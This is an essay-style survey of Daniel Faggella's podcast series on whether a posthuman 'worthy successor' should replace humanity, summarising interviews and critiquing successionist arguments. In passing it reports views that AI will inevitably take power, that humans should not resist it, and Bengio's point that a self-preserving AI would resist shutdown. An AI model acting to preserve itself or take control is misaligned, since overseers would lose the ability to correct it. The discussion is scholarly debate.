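# The Worthy Successor Interviews on Daniel Faggella's Podcast The Trajectory

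## The podcast and the question it asks

The Trajectory is a podcast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and about what should come after humanity. Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI market-research firm Emerj, launched it in March 2024. Its longest series, Worthy Successor, began in July 2024 and had reached its thirtieth episode by 22 May 2026. In the series, Faggella asks researchers and philosophers what kind of posthuman intelligence, if any, would deserve to steer the future in our place. A posthuman intelligence is a mind, artificial or descended from humans, that is far more capable than any human.

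Faggella's day job is at Emerj, which he founded to track where AI adds business value or changes the work inside banks, drug developers and retailers. John Koetsier, in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, an interview for the podcast TechFirst, says Faggella has interviewed nearly a thousand AI leaders. Few of those conversations touched on the posthuman future. Faggella explained that an interview with the head of technology at a big bank is spent on banking, and that most executives find the posthuman future either crazy or too unpleasant to think about. He said they expect their children to be enjoying the family lake house in twenty years.

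Most of the people who have an answer for Faggella have worried about AGI before, and he said he generally has to "catch people after that realization happens". The podcast's guests already take a posthuman future seriously, so their views are poor evidence of what AI developers in general think.

Eight or nine years before the Koetsier interview, Faggella polled some 30 or 40 researchers with doctorates about AI risk. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who later became the first guest, replied that the risk wasn't worth considering even over the next hundred years. Bengio later told Faggella that he had thought so because the systems of the time were so stupid up close that nobody working on them could imagine them taking off, and because he had resisted the thought that his life's work might help to end humanity.

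Faggella opened the podcast on 7 March 2024 with a five-minute introduction that promised "realpolitik" on AGI. Under most episodes he prints the same three questions, which *Explore every episode of the podcast The Trajectory*, a catalogue of 22 early episodes, reproduces:

- Who are the power players in AGI, and what are their incentives?
- Which posthuman future are we heading for, and which one should we be heading for?
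- What should we do about it?

The Worthy Successor series grew out of the "should" in the middle question.

### AGI Destinations

Faggella asked a looser version of that question in the podcast's first series, AGI Destinations, which ran for five episodes between March and June 2024. He described the series as about the "preferable and non-preferable futures" that humanity might strive towards. The guests after Bengio were Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who funds AI safety work; Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher who returned in 2026; Dileep George of Google DeepMind; and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Faggella had recorded the Hendrycks interview in October 2023, months before the podcast began.

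The episode titles come from the host's side and show how far apart he thought these guests were. In them, Bengio is against blasting off to AGI "just yet", Tallinn makes the case for a pause, Goertzel warns that regulating AGI may do more harm than good, and Hendrycks discusses avoiding an arms race. George's title, "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor", bears most directly on what followed.

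That title names the alternative that Faggella sets aside in the later series. If AI can stay a tool for good, however powerful it gets, nobody has to decide what would make a good successor. Faggella doesn't think a tool is the right end point for AI. He told a reporter he invited to his symposium on the worthy successor idea that the event was about "posthuman transition" and not about AGI that serves humanity as a tool forever, according to a WIRED excerpt on the Center for Genetics and Society's site.

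Faggella linked an essay from his firm Emerj, *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, with four of the five Destinations episodes. The essay starts from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending poverty and hunger. It argues that people who could never agree on a utopia can still agree on goals like these, but that the goals give no guidance on which long-run futures to approach or avoid as the human condition changes. The interviews were one way to collect ideas for such futures.

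The Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), an interview published on 3 May, nearly three months before the Worthy Successor series began, has a fifteen-minute chapter on what a worthy successor is. Faggella at first kept the old description about preferable and non-preferable futures for the new series. In the fourth episode, in September 2024, he switched to the wording he has used since, about "the kinds of posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future". Show notes get copied from one episode to the next, so the date of the change may not mean much. Still, the new wording narrows the question, because guests now have to start by saying what would make a posthuman intelligence deserving, while those in the first series could answer that none should exist.

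### The Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix

Faggella compares the answers using a nine-cell grid he calls the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix. He built it because he thought the debate between accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, and "doomers", who expect it to end in catastrophe, left out most of the positions people hold.

The columns show what future a person hopes for. People in column 1, preservation, think nothing that comes close to exceeding humans should ever exist, and want hard international rules against it, like those against human cloning. People in column 2, progression, would allow brain augmentation and even strong AI, mostly as a tool for exploring and learning, with humanity still at the core. People in column 3, ascension, think intelligence should keep rising past us, as it rose past everything before us.

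The rows show how to get there. Row A is control, meaning very tight national and international regulation, which risks authoritarianism. Row B is collaboration through treaties and bodies like the United Nations, which is roughly the present arrangement. Row C is open development with no regulation. The two axes aren't fully independent, since people who want preservation tend to move towards control. Faggella says this is because little else could stop the technology from advancing.

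| | 1. Preservation | 2. Progression | 3. Ascension |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Control** | Roman Yampolskiy, on the border with A2 | | |
| **B. Collaboration** | | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Faggella |
| **C. Open** | | | William Gibson's cyberpunk fiction (Koetsier's suggestion) |

Bengio is at B2. By temperament he leans towards openness in technology, which would put him in row C, but he thinks open-sourcing something this powerful could go very badly, and that moves him up to row B. He regards humans as part of nature and is open to an eventual ascension, but he wants it to be much more gradual, with a human core of values and a good deal of sympathy for the people and other creatures alive now. So Faggella puts him in column 2.

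Faggella places himself at B3 but adds that it may make sense to "hang out" in B2 for a while, so he and Bengio differ less than their cells suggest. Both would accept ascension some day, and neither wants a race to it. A good part of their difference is about timing, which the grid doesn't measure. Koetsier couldn't say where he belonged, even after the whole Matrix was explained to him. He liked the idea of some augmentation but wanted to keep his individuality. Faggella describes the Matrix as a guide for conversation, not a set of permanent labels, and it works better as a guide than as a measurement.

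### "A Worthy Successor"

The series takes its name from Faggella's essay *A Worthy Successor: The Purpose of AGI*. He defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would "gladly prefer" to have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He holds that creating one should be the moral aim of advanced AI. Many people would grant that a better mind than ours is possible without thinking that the purpose of AI research is to produce it.

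His reason for the stronger claim begins with evolution. He told Koetsier that humanity came from fish with legs, before that from single cells, and before that from "wiggling amino acids". A person's life is vastly richer than anything at the start of that line, and presumably later forms of life could be richer than ours by as much again. Since it was good that life didn't stop at the amino acids, he reasons, it would be a loss if it stopped at humans.

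Faggella calls what grows along this line potentia, a term from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who used it to mean a thing's power to act and to go on existing. The word has caused some confusion. David Shapiro (2026), who used to hold the successor view but now rejects it, glosses potentia as "the spark of life" in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* and compares Faggella's view to a divine mandate. The argument doesn't require anything divine, but it does require the premise that richness of life is good whether or not the one who has it is human.

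Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has studied AI risk for many years and whom Faggella counts as a friend, denies that premise. In Faggella's telling, Yampolskiy finds value in his own consciousness and in his children and their descendants. On this view, a mind as far above ours as ours is above an earthworm's still wouldn't count, whatever it could experience, because it isn't human. It's hard to see what argument could change either man's mind, since Faggella thinks value lies in certain capacities and Yampolskiy thinks it lies in certain beings, and no fact about AI would settle which of them is right.

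*Why I am not a successionist* objects to a different step, the analogy with evolution. Humans descended from earlier apes. Suppose instead that chimpanzees had raised llamas for meat, and that the llamas had grown clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and taken over the planet. The world might then contain better minds, but the chimpanzees would have no heirs in the ordinary sense. AI looks more like the llamas than like a species descended from us. I think this objection makes the evolutionary story considerably less persuasive, since much of its appeal comes from picturing our successors as our descendants. It weakens the underlying premise less, because someone who values richness wherever it occurs can accept the llamas as successors.

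Faggella also concedes that past growth doesn't guarantee that the next step will be upward. He told Koetsier that a worthy successor won't come automatically, and that one can't run the first thing that "smells like strong AI" on an enormous number of chips and expect value to flourish across the galaxy. He wants coordination and forethought first, to avoid an arms race.

Faggella earlier described a worthy successor as an entity that would surpass all of humanity in capability, intelligence, power to survive "and (subsequently) moral value", a wording Shaun Sutner and Esther Ajao quote in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. The word "subsequently" is a problem because it makes moral value sound like a result of power, in which case any sufficiently powerful machine would qualify.

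Faggella now names two traits, sentience and autopoiesis, that rule out this reading. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, including pleasure and suffering. Autopoiesis is the process by which a system makes and maintains itself, and he extends the term to include life's development of new powers and forms.

A machine without sentience could outthink every human and spread through the galaxy without feeling anything. Faggella's case for going beyond humanity depends on the possibility of experience richer than ours, and such a machine would have no experience at all. Handing the future to it would undo the long development from amino acids to beings that feel.

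A sentient machine without autopoiesis would fail for a different reason. It could feel great pleasure and stay exactly as it is for a billion years, but no new kinds of mind or value would arise, and Faggella wants that growth to continue. Bliss of this sort is evidently not why he wants a successor. He told Koetsier that the best fate he could imagine for himself was an upload into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware that simulates a trillion years of bliss, but he called this charity, to last until the great intelligence found something productive to do with the hardware.

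People dispute how separate the two traits are. The term autopoiesis comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, and some skeptics of AI consciousness, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, hold that a system can't be conscious without it. If they are right, a machine that lacks autopoiesis also lacks sentience. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sees no reason to accept this link and describes an AI system that would be autopoietic in a minimal sense. Faggella's extended sense of the term requires much more than self-maintenance, so such a system would fall well short of it.

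Recognising a worthy successor is harder than defining one. Signs of power are easy enough to picture. On Sutner and Ajao's podcast, Faggella described an intelligence that could populate galaxies or perhaps escape into other dimensions, but an unfeeling machine might do those things too. He offered Koetsier only a tentative suggestion about sentience, that brain-computer interfaces might help make AI conscious to some degree by bringing its development closer to actual neurons. The "gladly prefer" in his definition also depends as much on the person judging as on the machine, since a persuasive system could win people's consent without deserving it.

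### What he asks the guests

The interviews return to a handful of questions, which show through in the titles and notes that Faggella's side writes for the episodes:

- **What traits would make a successor worthy?** Peter Singer's episode, the tenth, has the title *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, while Jeff Hawkins's, the fifth, is about an AGI that preserves knowledge.
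- **Must it be conscious?** The twelfth episode, with the astronomer Martin Rees, puts the condition in its title: *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.
- **What becomes of humans?** This runs from the first episode, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Faggella called *AGI That Saves Room for Us*.
- **Is humanity the centre of value at all?** In *Life Is Bigger Than Humanity*, the nineteenth episode, the cosmologist Brian Thomas Swimme starts from the claim that it isn't.
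- **What should innovators and regulators do now?** Faggella uses these words in the question list for AGI Governance, a separate series that he began in November 2024. They are a more practical version of the podcast's standing question about what to do.

Faggella's own view of humanity's fate is bleaker than many of his guests might like. He calls the idea of merging with godlike machines lovely but doubts it. He told Koetsier that we don't let goldfinches set policy on criminal law or sewers, and that he couldn't see what his own intelligence would add to a planet-sized computer. He expects humanity to "attenuate", or fade out, and hopes the fading will be pleasant.

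### Is Faggella a successionist?

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. In *AI After Us*, an interview recorded on 7 January 2026, Robert Wright (2026) raised the label with Faggella, then discussed whether AI will have any use for us and which kinds of succession to avoid.

By the definition just given, Faggella's statements to other interviewers make him a successionist with conditions. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that building a worthy successor is worth trying if human extinction is nearly inevitable, and objects only to choosing succession because the AI would be better. Faggella's views fit both cases. He thinks humanity will probably fade out after AGI whatever we prefer, but he also told Koetsier that the blooming of ascension would be "the great moral good", which is a reason to want it even if we could refuse.

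His conditions still rule out many outcomes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on how humanity might lose the power to set its own goals, counts him among the more nuanced successionists, who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, though it adds that their position still leaves room for AI to replace humanity as we know it. He also opposes a reckless race that hands the future to whichever system arrives first, and the two traits he requires exclude a successor that feels nothing or has stopped growing. But he offers little assurance that anyone can enforce these conditions. Discussing how humanity fades out, he told Sutner and Ajao's podcast, "I don't think we'll have much control," and added that we might at least try to arrange a nice way of bowing out.

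## The first six interviews, July to October 2024

Faggella released the first six Worthy Successor interviews two to four weeks apart. The dates and titles in this table come from *Explore every episode of the podcast The Trajectory*.

| Episode | Date (2024) | Guest | Field | Faggella's title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 July | Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | AGI That Saves Room for Us |
| 2 | 9 August | Richard Sutton | Reinforcement learning | Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place |
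| 3 | 23 August | Anders Sandberg | Computational neuroscience | Blooming the Space of Intelligence and Value |
| 4 | 13 September | Scott Aaronson | Theoretical computer science | AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them |
| 5 | 11 October | Jeff Hawkins | AI based on neuroscience | Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us |
| 6 | 25 October | Joscha Bach | Cognitive science | Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games |

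The guests' own books, talks and posts are a better guide to their reasons than the titles are.

### Bostrom and Sutton on whether humans keep a place

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed three months before his episode. The "room for us" in the title fits an argument from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). If people told an AI to do whatever is morally best, and that turned out to be creating as much pleasure as possible, the AI would rebuild everything, including human bodies, into whatever material produces the most pleasure. Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way for humans. The AI would still have roughly a hundred billion other galaxies, and people would have more than they could use for billions of years.

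He and the researcher Carl Shulman made a similar proposal in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They imagined artificial minds that get far more wellbeing than people do from the same resources. Giving those minds 99.99% of the resources and humans 0.01% would be almost as good for total wellbeing as giving the minds everything. It could also leave humans very rich, if the economy has grown enough.

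Leaving room for humans looks like a small sacrifice in these figures, but they describe a successor that has already spread through space. When it first takes over, it has only Earth and its surroundings, so leaving them to us would be a large sacrifice. A successor that cares only about the total would also want the last galaxy, however small the gain. In *Nick Bostrom*, his notes to the episode, Faggella linked a relevant paper by Dan Hendrycks, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which argues that competition will tend to favour selfish AI systems. If so, the systems that leave room for us may lose to ones that don't, and somebody would have to secure the human share before the handover.

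Sutton doubts that anybody is in a position to do that. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. At the time of the interview he was a professor at the University of Alberta and a researcher at Keen Technologies, an AGI lab that the programmer John Carmack had founded in 2022. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him on another podcast in September 2025, he gave his case for succession in four steps:

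1. Nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, and no body can settle how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass to AI, or to people augmented by it. The first step of his argument is close to the title of his 2024 episode, so his core view doesn't seem to have changed in the year between. He granted Patel that the outcome could be bad as well as good, and said he would prefer the change to be voluntary. He also thought people could choose whether to see the new minds as their offspring or as strangers.

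Sutton also makes a moral argument. At an event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical and that humans should not resist the rise of AI. He warned that systems kept in an inferior status might eventually assert their place as our successors.

The four steps are weaker than they look. Human societies often fail to coordinate, but they have sometimes held back a technology, as with human cloning, so the lack of a world government doesn't show that nobody can slow or shape AI. The last step is also doubtful, since the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. A much larger gap in intelligence might well change that, but that claim needs an argument. Even if succession is inevitable, that is no reason to welcome it. Any reason has to come from the moral argument, which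 depends on whether the systems have interests that confinement would harm.

Yoshua Bengio has raised an objection that applies to the moral argument, though he didn't aim it at Sutton in particular. In *Illusions of AI Consciousness*, published in *Science* in September 2025, he and Eric Elmoznino warned against treating AI systems as conscious beings with rights. A system that wants to preserve itself has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and rights would make switching it off harder. They would rather developers build systems that both are and seem more like tools. Sutton could reply that a being with real interests has a claim on us even when honouring it is dangerous. Bengio would presumably answer that we should avoid creating that being until we know how to live with it, which again raises the question of whether anyone can hold the technology back.

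Sutton and Bostrom are closer to each other than the titles suggest. Sutton doesn't say in his four steps that the successors will leave humans with nothing, and Bostrom is willing to let other minds have nearly everything. They differ over whether humans can set terms in advance. If Sutton is right about control, people can hope for Bostrom's one galaxy but can't insist on it.

### Sandberg on more kinds of mind

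Sandberg, a former colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, had moved to the Mimir Center for Long-Term Futures Research by the time of his episode. The episode is the third in the series, as its title says, although the show notes list it as the second. The phrase "blooming the space" of intelligence and value implies that human minds are a small part of the range of possible minds, and that the rest of that range may contain things worth valuing. On this view, a great variety of minds would succeed humanity, rather than a single heir.

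Sandberg has long defended one route to such variety. In a 2001 essay he argued for morphological freedom, people's right to modify their own bodies as they wish. If many people used that right for long enough, their descendants might differ from one another more than any two species do now. Nobody would have to choose a successor for everyone, and each person would consent to their own modifications.

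Consent offers less guidance when people build new minds from scratch, because a mind can't agree in advance to being made. Variety isn't always valuable either. A mind capable of a new form of agony would widen the space of experience, but almost nobody would want it. Widening that space therefore requires some standard for which experiences are worth adding. Three weeks later, Faggella and Aaronson argued over whether humans could understand such a standard.

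### Aaronson on minds that nobody can copy

Aaronson holds a chair in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, and had just finished two years on leave at OpenAI. He published *My podcast with Dan Faggella* (Aaronson, 2024) on his blog two days after the episode, and wrote there that the conversation was nearly all moral philosophy and had almost nothing to do with physics. The episode's first description mistakenly gave him Sandberg's credentials, and Faggella corrected it after readers pointed out the error.

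In the interview, Aaronson attacked "meat chauvinism", the idea that a mind matters only if it runs on flesh. He doesn't think the material can make a moral difference by itself. He argued that if nerve cells turned out to work by a different chemistry, but people behaved exactly as before, nobody's moral standing would change.

He does think humans may be special in another way. Anyone with enough access can copy a computer program, run it again to see what it will do, or restore it to an earlier state. It may be impossible to do any of this to a person. The idea is based on the no-cloning theorem, which rules out any process that can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. A short proof uses the overlap *s* between two states. The overlap is 0 when a measurement can tell the states apart perfectly and 1 when they are identical. Quantum processes leave overlaps unchanged, but a copier would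 turn two originals with overlap *s* into two pairs with overlap *s*². Since *s* equals *s*² only when *s* is 0 or 1, no process can copy both of two states that partly overlap.

Aaronson speculates that quantum details of this sort, amplified by the brain, sometimes tip a person's choices. He said he would drop the idea without apology if the evidence went against it.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected at length in the comments. She wrote that she makes decisions by working out what serves her goals, which makes her fairly predictable, and that a creature whose choices came from arbitrary quantum information would hardly count as an agent. Aaronson replied that a choice can fall between being fully determined by reasons and being pure noise, because there are often good reasons for each of two actions. His example was ChatGPT choosing between two next words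 that each have a probability above 30%. After a person has chosen, their dispositions can explain the choice, but nobody could have known beforehand which dispositions would prevail.

Kosoy's stronger objection was a story in which an evil scientist replaces the unknown quantum state in the brain of a baby, Alice, with one he has prepared and recorded. Alice grows up, becomes a computer scientist, marries Bob and has three children, and nobody notices anything odd. The scientist could in principle copy her, because he keeps the records in his volcano lair. Kosoy asked whether Bob should stop regarding Alice as a person if he finds out, and whether blowing up the lair would make her conscious.

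Aaronson answered with his own story, in which somebody takes you to a warehouse that holds a thousand identical copies of a person you love, shoots a few, and offers to print more. He thought you obviously wouldn't feel the same about these copies as you did about the one person you believed irreplaceable. Being copyable changes how an entity deals with the rest of the world, and Aaronson thinks such a change, unlike microscopic physics, can matter morally.

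The warehouse shows that losing one copy is less of a loss when others remain, but not that a copy's pain matters less while it lasts. Kosoy made the related point about rewinding that if Bob loves Alice, he shouldn't erase her memories against her wishes, even if he can. Another commenter noted that an assault is still wrong if the attacker wipes the victim's memory afterwards. Aaronson's idea works better as an account of why a person's death is irreparable than as a test of who counts.

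This kind of human uniqueness could still matter for a successor. Aaronson had earlier raised the idea of teaching AI to value it, which would give a far more capable mind some reason to keep people around. One of his readers objected that every animal with neurons would have the same uniqueness, and that an AI told to protect it might destroy humanity and load everyone's states into a quantum computer to preserve them.

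### Aaronson and Faggella on moral realism

In the interview, Faggella and Aaronson disagreed mainly about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Faggella held that a future AGI's values would probably be as incomprehensible to us as ours are to a sea snail, and that we should accept that. Aaronson replied that rules such as the Golden Rule might be moral universals that every thriving civilisation accepts, just as every one would agree that 5 is a prime number. He added that if he is wrong, and our descendants' morality will be wholly alien, he finds it hard to have any preferences about their future at all.

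Faggella replied under the post that the Golden Rule is mostly "a mammalian thing" that probably won't have close equivalents in minds vastly beyond ours. He hoped Aaronson was right, since a fundamental moral truth might protect us from AGI, but he wasn't optimistic.

Aaronson's position was more tentative than the comparison with prime numbers suggests. He told a commenter that he had never expressed confidence in moral realism and only wanted to keep the possibility open. He answered people who found it odd that only humans should know a universal morality by pointing out that no other known animal understands complex numbers, yet few people take that as proof that complex numbers are a human quirk. He also argued that consistently denying moral truth leads to the terrifying conclusion that the only question about the Nazis is whether they won.

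A commenter named David pointed out the weak point in the analogy, which is that arithmetic describes while morality prescribes, and it isn't clear how anyone could test a prescription. He added that lions and tigers routinely kill cubs that aren't their own, so either the rule against this isn't universal or whole species are immoral. Aaronson replied that we don't test 2+2=4 either. If putting two objects beside two others always produced five, we would conclude that physics makes an extra object appear, not that arithmetic is wrong. His reply shows that some truths aren't empirical, but it doesn't show that any moral claims are among them.

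Even if Aaronson is right about moral truth, that truth may not protect humans. Humans who accept the Golden Rule don't apply it to sea snails, and Aaronson himself has trouble regarding snails as moral agents. A successor could likewise accept the rule but apply it only to minds at its own level. We also might not understand its morality, since some moral truths could be too hard for us, as some theorems are too hard for most people. But the sea snail comparison may overstate the gap. A commenter called Tu argued that ethics tries to reduce complicated decisions to a few basic principles, and thought we could probably understand a superintelligence's principles even if it applied them far better than we do.

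Whether a successor's values could be beyond our understanding and still be better by our own standards depends on whether we fail to understand its means or its aims. A chess player can't follow many of a strong program's moves but knows that the program plays better, because both are trying to win. Similarly, a successor might reduce suffering by means that no human could follow, and we could still call it better because we share that aim. If we couldn't understand its aims, we would have no standard to judge them by, and calling them better would be meaningless. Aaronson's second answer seems right in that case.

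Faggella has one way around this, which is that the change could happen gradually, with each generation of minds understanding and approving the next. His title for the episode, which mentions an AGI that "evolves our values", seems to suggest this. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz summarises a conversation on the subject between the AI researcher Katja Grace and the economist Robin Hanson. Grace thinks it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she considers good. Hanson pointed out that human values have already changed a great deal and will keep changing without AI, and asked whether fears about AI are about the speed of change or the kind of change.

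Hanson's point makes it hard to insist that our present values should be final. But each generation might approve of the next while the first would be appalled by the last. If a long mathematical proof starts from true premises, its conclusion is also true, because every step follows rules that preserve truth. Moral change would need similar rules before the first generation could trust the result, and Aaronson and Faggella were arguing about something close to whether any exist.

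The problem is worse for Faggella than for Aaronson because Faggella defines a worthy successor as one that we would gladly prefer to humanity, and nobody can sensibly prefer values that they can't grasp at all. He could fairly answer that we judge the successor by its sentience and growth, which we partly understand. But then the values that matter for the choice aren't as alien to us as a human's are to a sea snail.

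Aaronson's indifference has limits too. Declining to judge an alien civilisation is reasonable, but people can still judge how it comes about and whether those alive at the time survive it, and in practice Aaronson does. The interview ended on AI regulation, and nine days before its release he had published his support for SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required anyone spending over $100 million to train a model to notify the government and submit a safety plan. He thought such a law would help most if the dangers arrive slowly enough for governments to respond step by step. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of that month.

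### Hawkins on knowledge and Bach on long games

Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and founded the neuroscience company Numenta, would keep something more definite than values. In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he separates the older parts of the brain, which produce drives such as fear and hunger, from the neocortex, which learns a model of the world. He argues that an intelligent machine needs something like the neocortex but will have the drives only if somebody builds them in. He therefore sees little danger of machines seizing power for their own ends, and little wrong in unplugging one that doesn't fear it. Sutton's worry about slavery would not apply to such a machine.

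Hawkins also argues in the book that our knowledge of the universe is more worth preserving than our genes, which only make copies of themselves. He proposes keeping an archive of that knowledge in orbit around the Sun, where some later intelligence might find it, and sending intelligent machines to places where people can't live. Faggella's title for the episode combines the two ideas by describing a machine that carries our knowledge beyond us.

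That might not be enough by Faggella's own criteria. A machine could preserve and extend all of science without experiencing anything. The lack of drives that makes Hawkins's machine safe also removes much of what people usually mean by a life going well. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake can accept this, but someone who thinks knowledge matters because minds enjoy and use it would also want such minds to exist.

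Bach, then an AI strategist at Liquid AI, gave the longest of the six interviews, at two hours. In the title, Faggella credits him with an AGI that plays "the longest games". In game theory, a longer game can lead selfish players to cooperate, and one of Aaronson's commenters had suggested that moral values could arise this way. In a standard version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each per round, two who cheat get 1 each, and a player who cheats alone gets 5. Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats forever, and values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before. Cooperating is worth 3/(1−*d*) in total, while cheating now is worth 5 + *d*/(1−*d*). Cooperating is worth at least as much as cheating when *d* is at least 1/2, so a player who cares enough about the future has a selfish reason to cooperate.

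If this is why playing long games is a mark of a worthy successor, it would support Aaronson's hope that something like the Golden Rule is universal. But it only works between players who can reward or punish each other. A mind with nothing to gain or fear from humans could play very long games without including us. It might spare us anyway, hoping that a still stronger mind would follow the same custom towards it, but that is a weak reason to expect we would be safe.

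In *Joscha Bach*, his notes to the episode, Faggella called it the "sixth and final installment" of the series, but he resumed the series in March 2025.

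## The series resumes in 2025 and moves into live events

Faggella spent the winter after the Bach interview on AGI Governance, his series about what innovators and regulators should do. Judging by the episode titles, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, wanted to slam the brakes on the arms race, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, discussed human augmentation as a safer route. Faggella then returned to the Worthy Successor series, which he had called finished. He interviewed the biologist Michael Levin for the seventh episode, on 14 March 2025, and eleven more episodes followed by the end of the year. The dates up to August come from the podcast's own list, and the later ones come from the podcast tracker CastFox.

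| Episode | Date (2025) | Guest | Field | Faggella's title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 March | Michael Levin | Developmental biology | Unfolding New Paradigms of Posthuman Intelligence |
| 8 | 25 April | Richard Ngo | AGI research | A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures |
| 9 | 23 May | Kristian Rönn | Technology business | A Blissful Successor Beyond Darwinian Life |
| 10 | 20 June | Peter Singer | Moral philosophy | Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good |
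| 11 | 18 July | Emmett Shear | AI business | AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life |
| 12 | 1 August | Martin Rees | Astronomy | If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside |
| 13 | 22 August | Ed Boyden | Neuroscience | Neurobiology as a Bridge to a Worthy Successor |
| 14 | 31 October | Blaise Agüera y Arcas | AI research | AGI Symbiosis and the Arrow of Intelligence |
| 15 | 14 November | Joe Carlsmith | Philosophy | A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor" |
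| 16 | 28 November | Robin Hanson | Economics | A Successor Must be Adaptive |
| 17 | 12 December | Michael Johnson | Consciousness research | Symmetry, Beauty, and the Shape of Consciousness |
| 18 | 26 December | David Sloan Wilson | Evolutionary biology | Darwinian Forces Shape the Earth Superorganism |

The 2025 interviews cover much more biology than the 2024 ones. That suits the series, because Faggella's case for a successor starts from evolution. Several of the guests have spent years studying what evolution produces and why, but they don't agree that it leads to good outcomes.

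### Levin, Ngo and Rees on the range of possible minds

Levin studies how cells build and repair bodies. In the best-known experiments from his laboratory at Tufts University, researchers cut up flatworms, which can regrow from fragments, and briefly changed the electrical signalling between the cells. Some fragments grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut those worms again in plain water, the pieces also grew two heads, although nobody had changed their genes. The plan for the body therefore lies partly in an electrical pattern that people can change.

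Levin (2025), in *Unfolding New Paradigms of Posthuman Intelligence*, disputed that our present embodiment is the best one, and results like these make his doubt plausible. He also sees minds of some sort at every level, from molecules to AI systems. He told Thought Economics, an interview site, that a continuum should be the default assumption and that anyone who wants sharp categories has to argue for them. Noema's *The Space Of Possible Minds* extends the continuum below the cell, to networks of genes and proteins that can undergo Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal that had no effect starts to trigger a response after being repeatedly paired with one that already did.

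If minds form a continuum, there is no sharp line at which a successor begins, and no reason to expect only one kind. Levin compares minds by what he calls the cognitive light cone, the size in space and time of the largest goals they can pursue. A bacterium pursues nearby sugar, while a person can work for people not yet born. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), he and several colleagues similarly linked intelligence to care, which allows for future minds that care about far more beings than any human can. But the light cone measures only the size of goals, so a conqueror planning a thousand-year empire has a larger one than a nurse thinking about tonight's patients. Levin and Faggella also discussed whether intelligence has to lead to empathy.

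Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, appears in the episode *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*. A state space is the set of all the conditions a system could be in, so the title suggests many acceptable futures rather than one ideal successor. In the episode notes, Faggella directs listeners to Ngo's fiction, which explores such futures one at a time. *The Gentle Romance* follows a man who at first won't switch on the AI assistant in his augmented-reality glasses, because he dislikes the thought of something judging him all the time, but who ends up living a fully virtual life. He probably wouldn't have chosen that life at the start. Gradual change in a society's values raises the same difficulty, because it can lead to a future that people wouldn't have chosen beforehand.

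Ngo's post *Moral strategies at different capability levels* (2022) gives a better idea of what could make one of these futures good. He distinguishes three ways of being good to somebody: caring about their welfare, helping them reach their own goals, and obeying them. He thinks care mainly suits dealings with much weaker beings, cooperation suits dealings with equals, and deference suits dealings with much stronger beings. A posthuman mind would then owe us care. But the stronger party decides what counts as welfare, as a good owner does for a dog, so a future could treat humans well and still give them no say in it.

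Rees seems more willing than most to give up that say. In the notes to the twelfth episode, Faggella writes that Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that design their own successors. Rees thinks wasting the chance of a far more diverse future would be a greater tragedy than losing our species.

### Rönn, Singer and Johnson on joy

A diverse future can still be miserable, so it matters how the successors feel. In *The Darwinian Trap* (2024), Rönn argues that selection favours whatever spreads, including behaviour that leaves everyone worse off. Faggella's title for Rönn's episode refers to a "blissful successor" beyond Darwinian life, which suggests a mind no longer subject to this selection.

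Singer, whom Faggella names in the podcast's standing description, was the next guest. He argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that equal interests deserve equal weight, regardless of species. On this view, humans have no claim to the future merely because they are human. A more intelligent successor would also not be justified in discounting human suffering, because Singer never made the weight of an interest depend on intelligence.

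Johnson wants to make such comparisons exact. In *Principia Qualia* (2016), he proposed that every conscious experience corresponds to a mathematical object, and that the more symmetrical the object, the more pleasant the experience. If he is right, someone could in principle check whether a candidate successor enjoys its existence. Nobody yet knows how to find the right object for a human brain, let alone a machine.

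### Shear, Agüera y Arcas and Boyden on joining with machines

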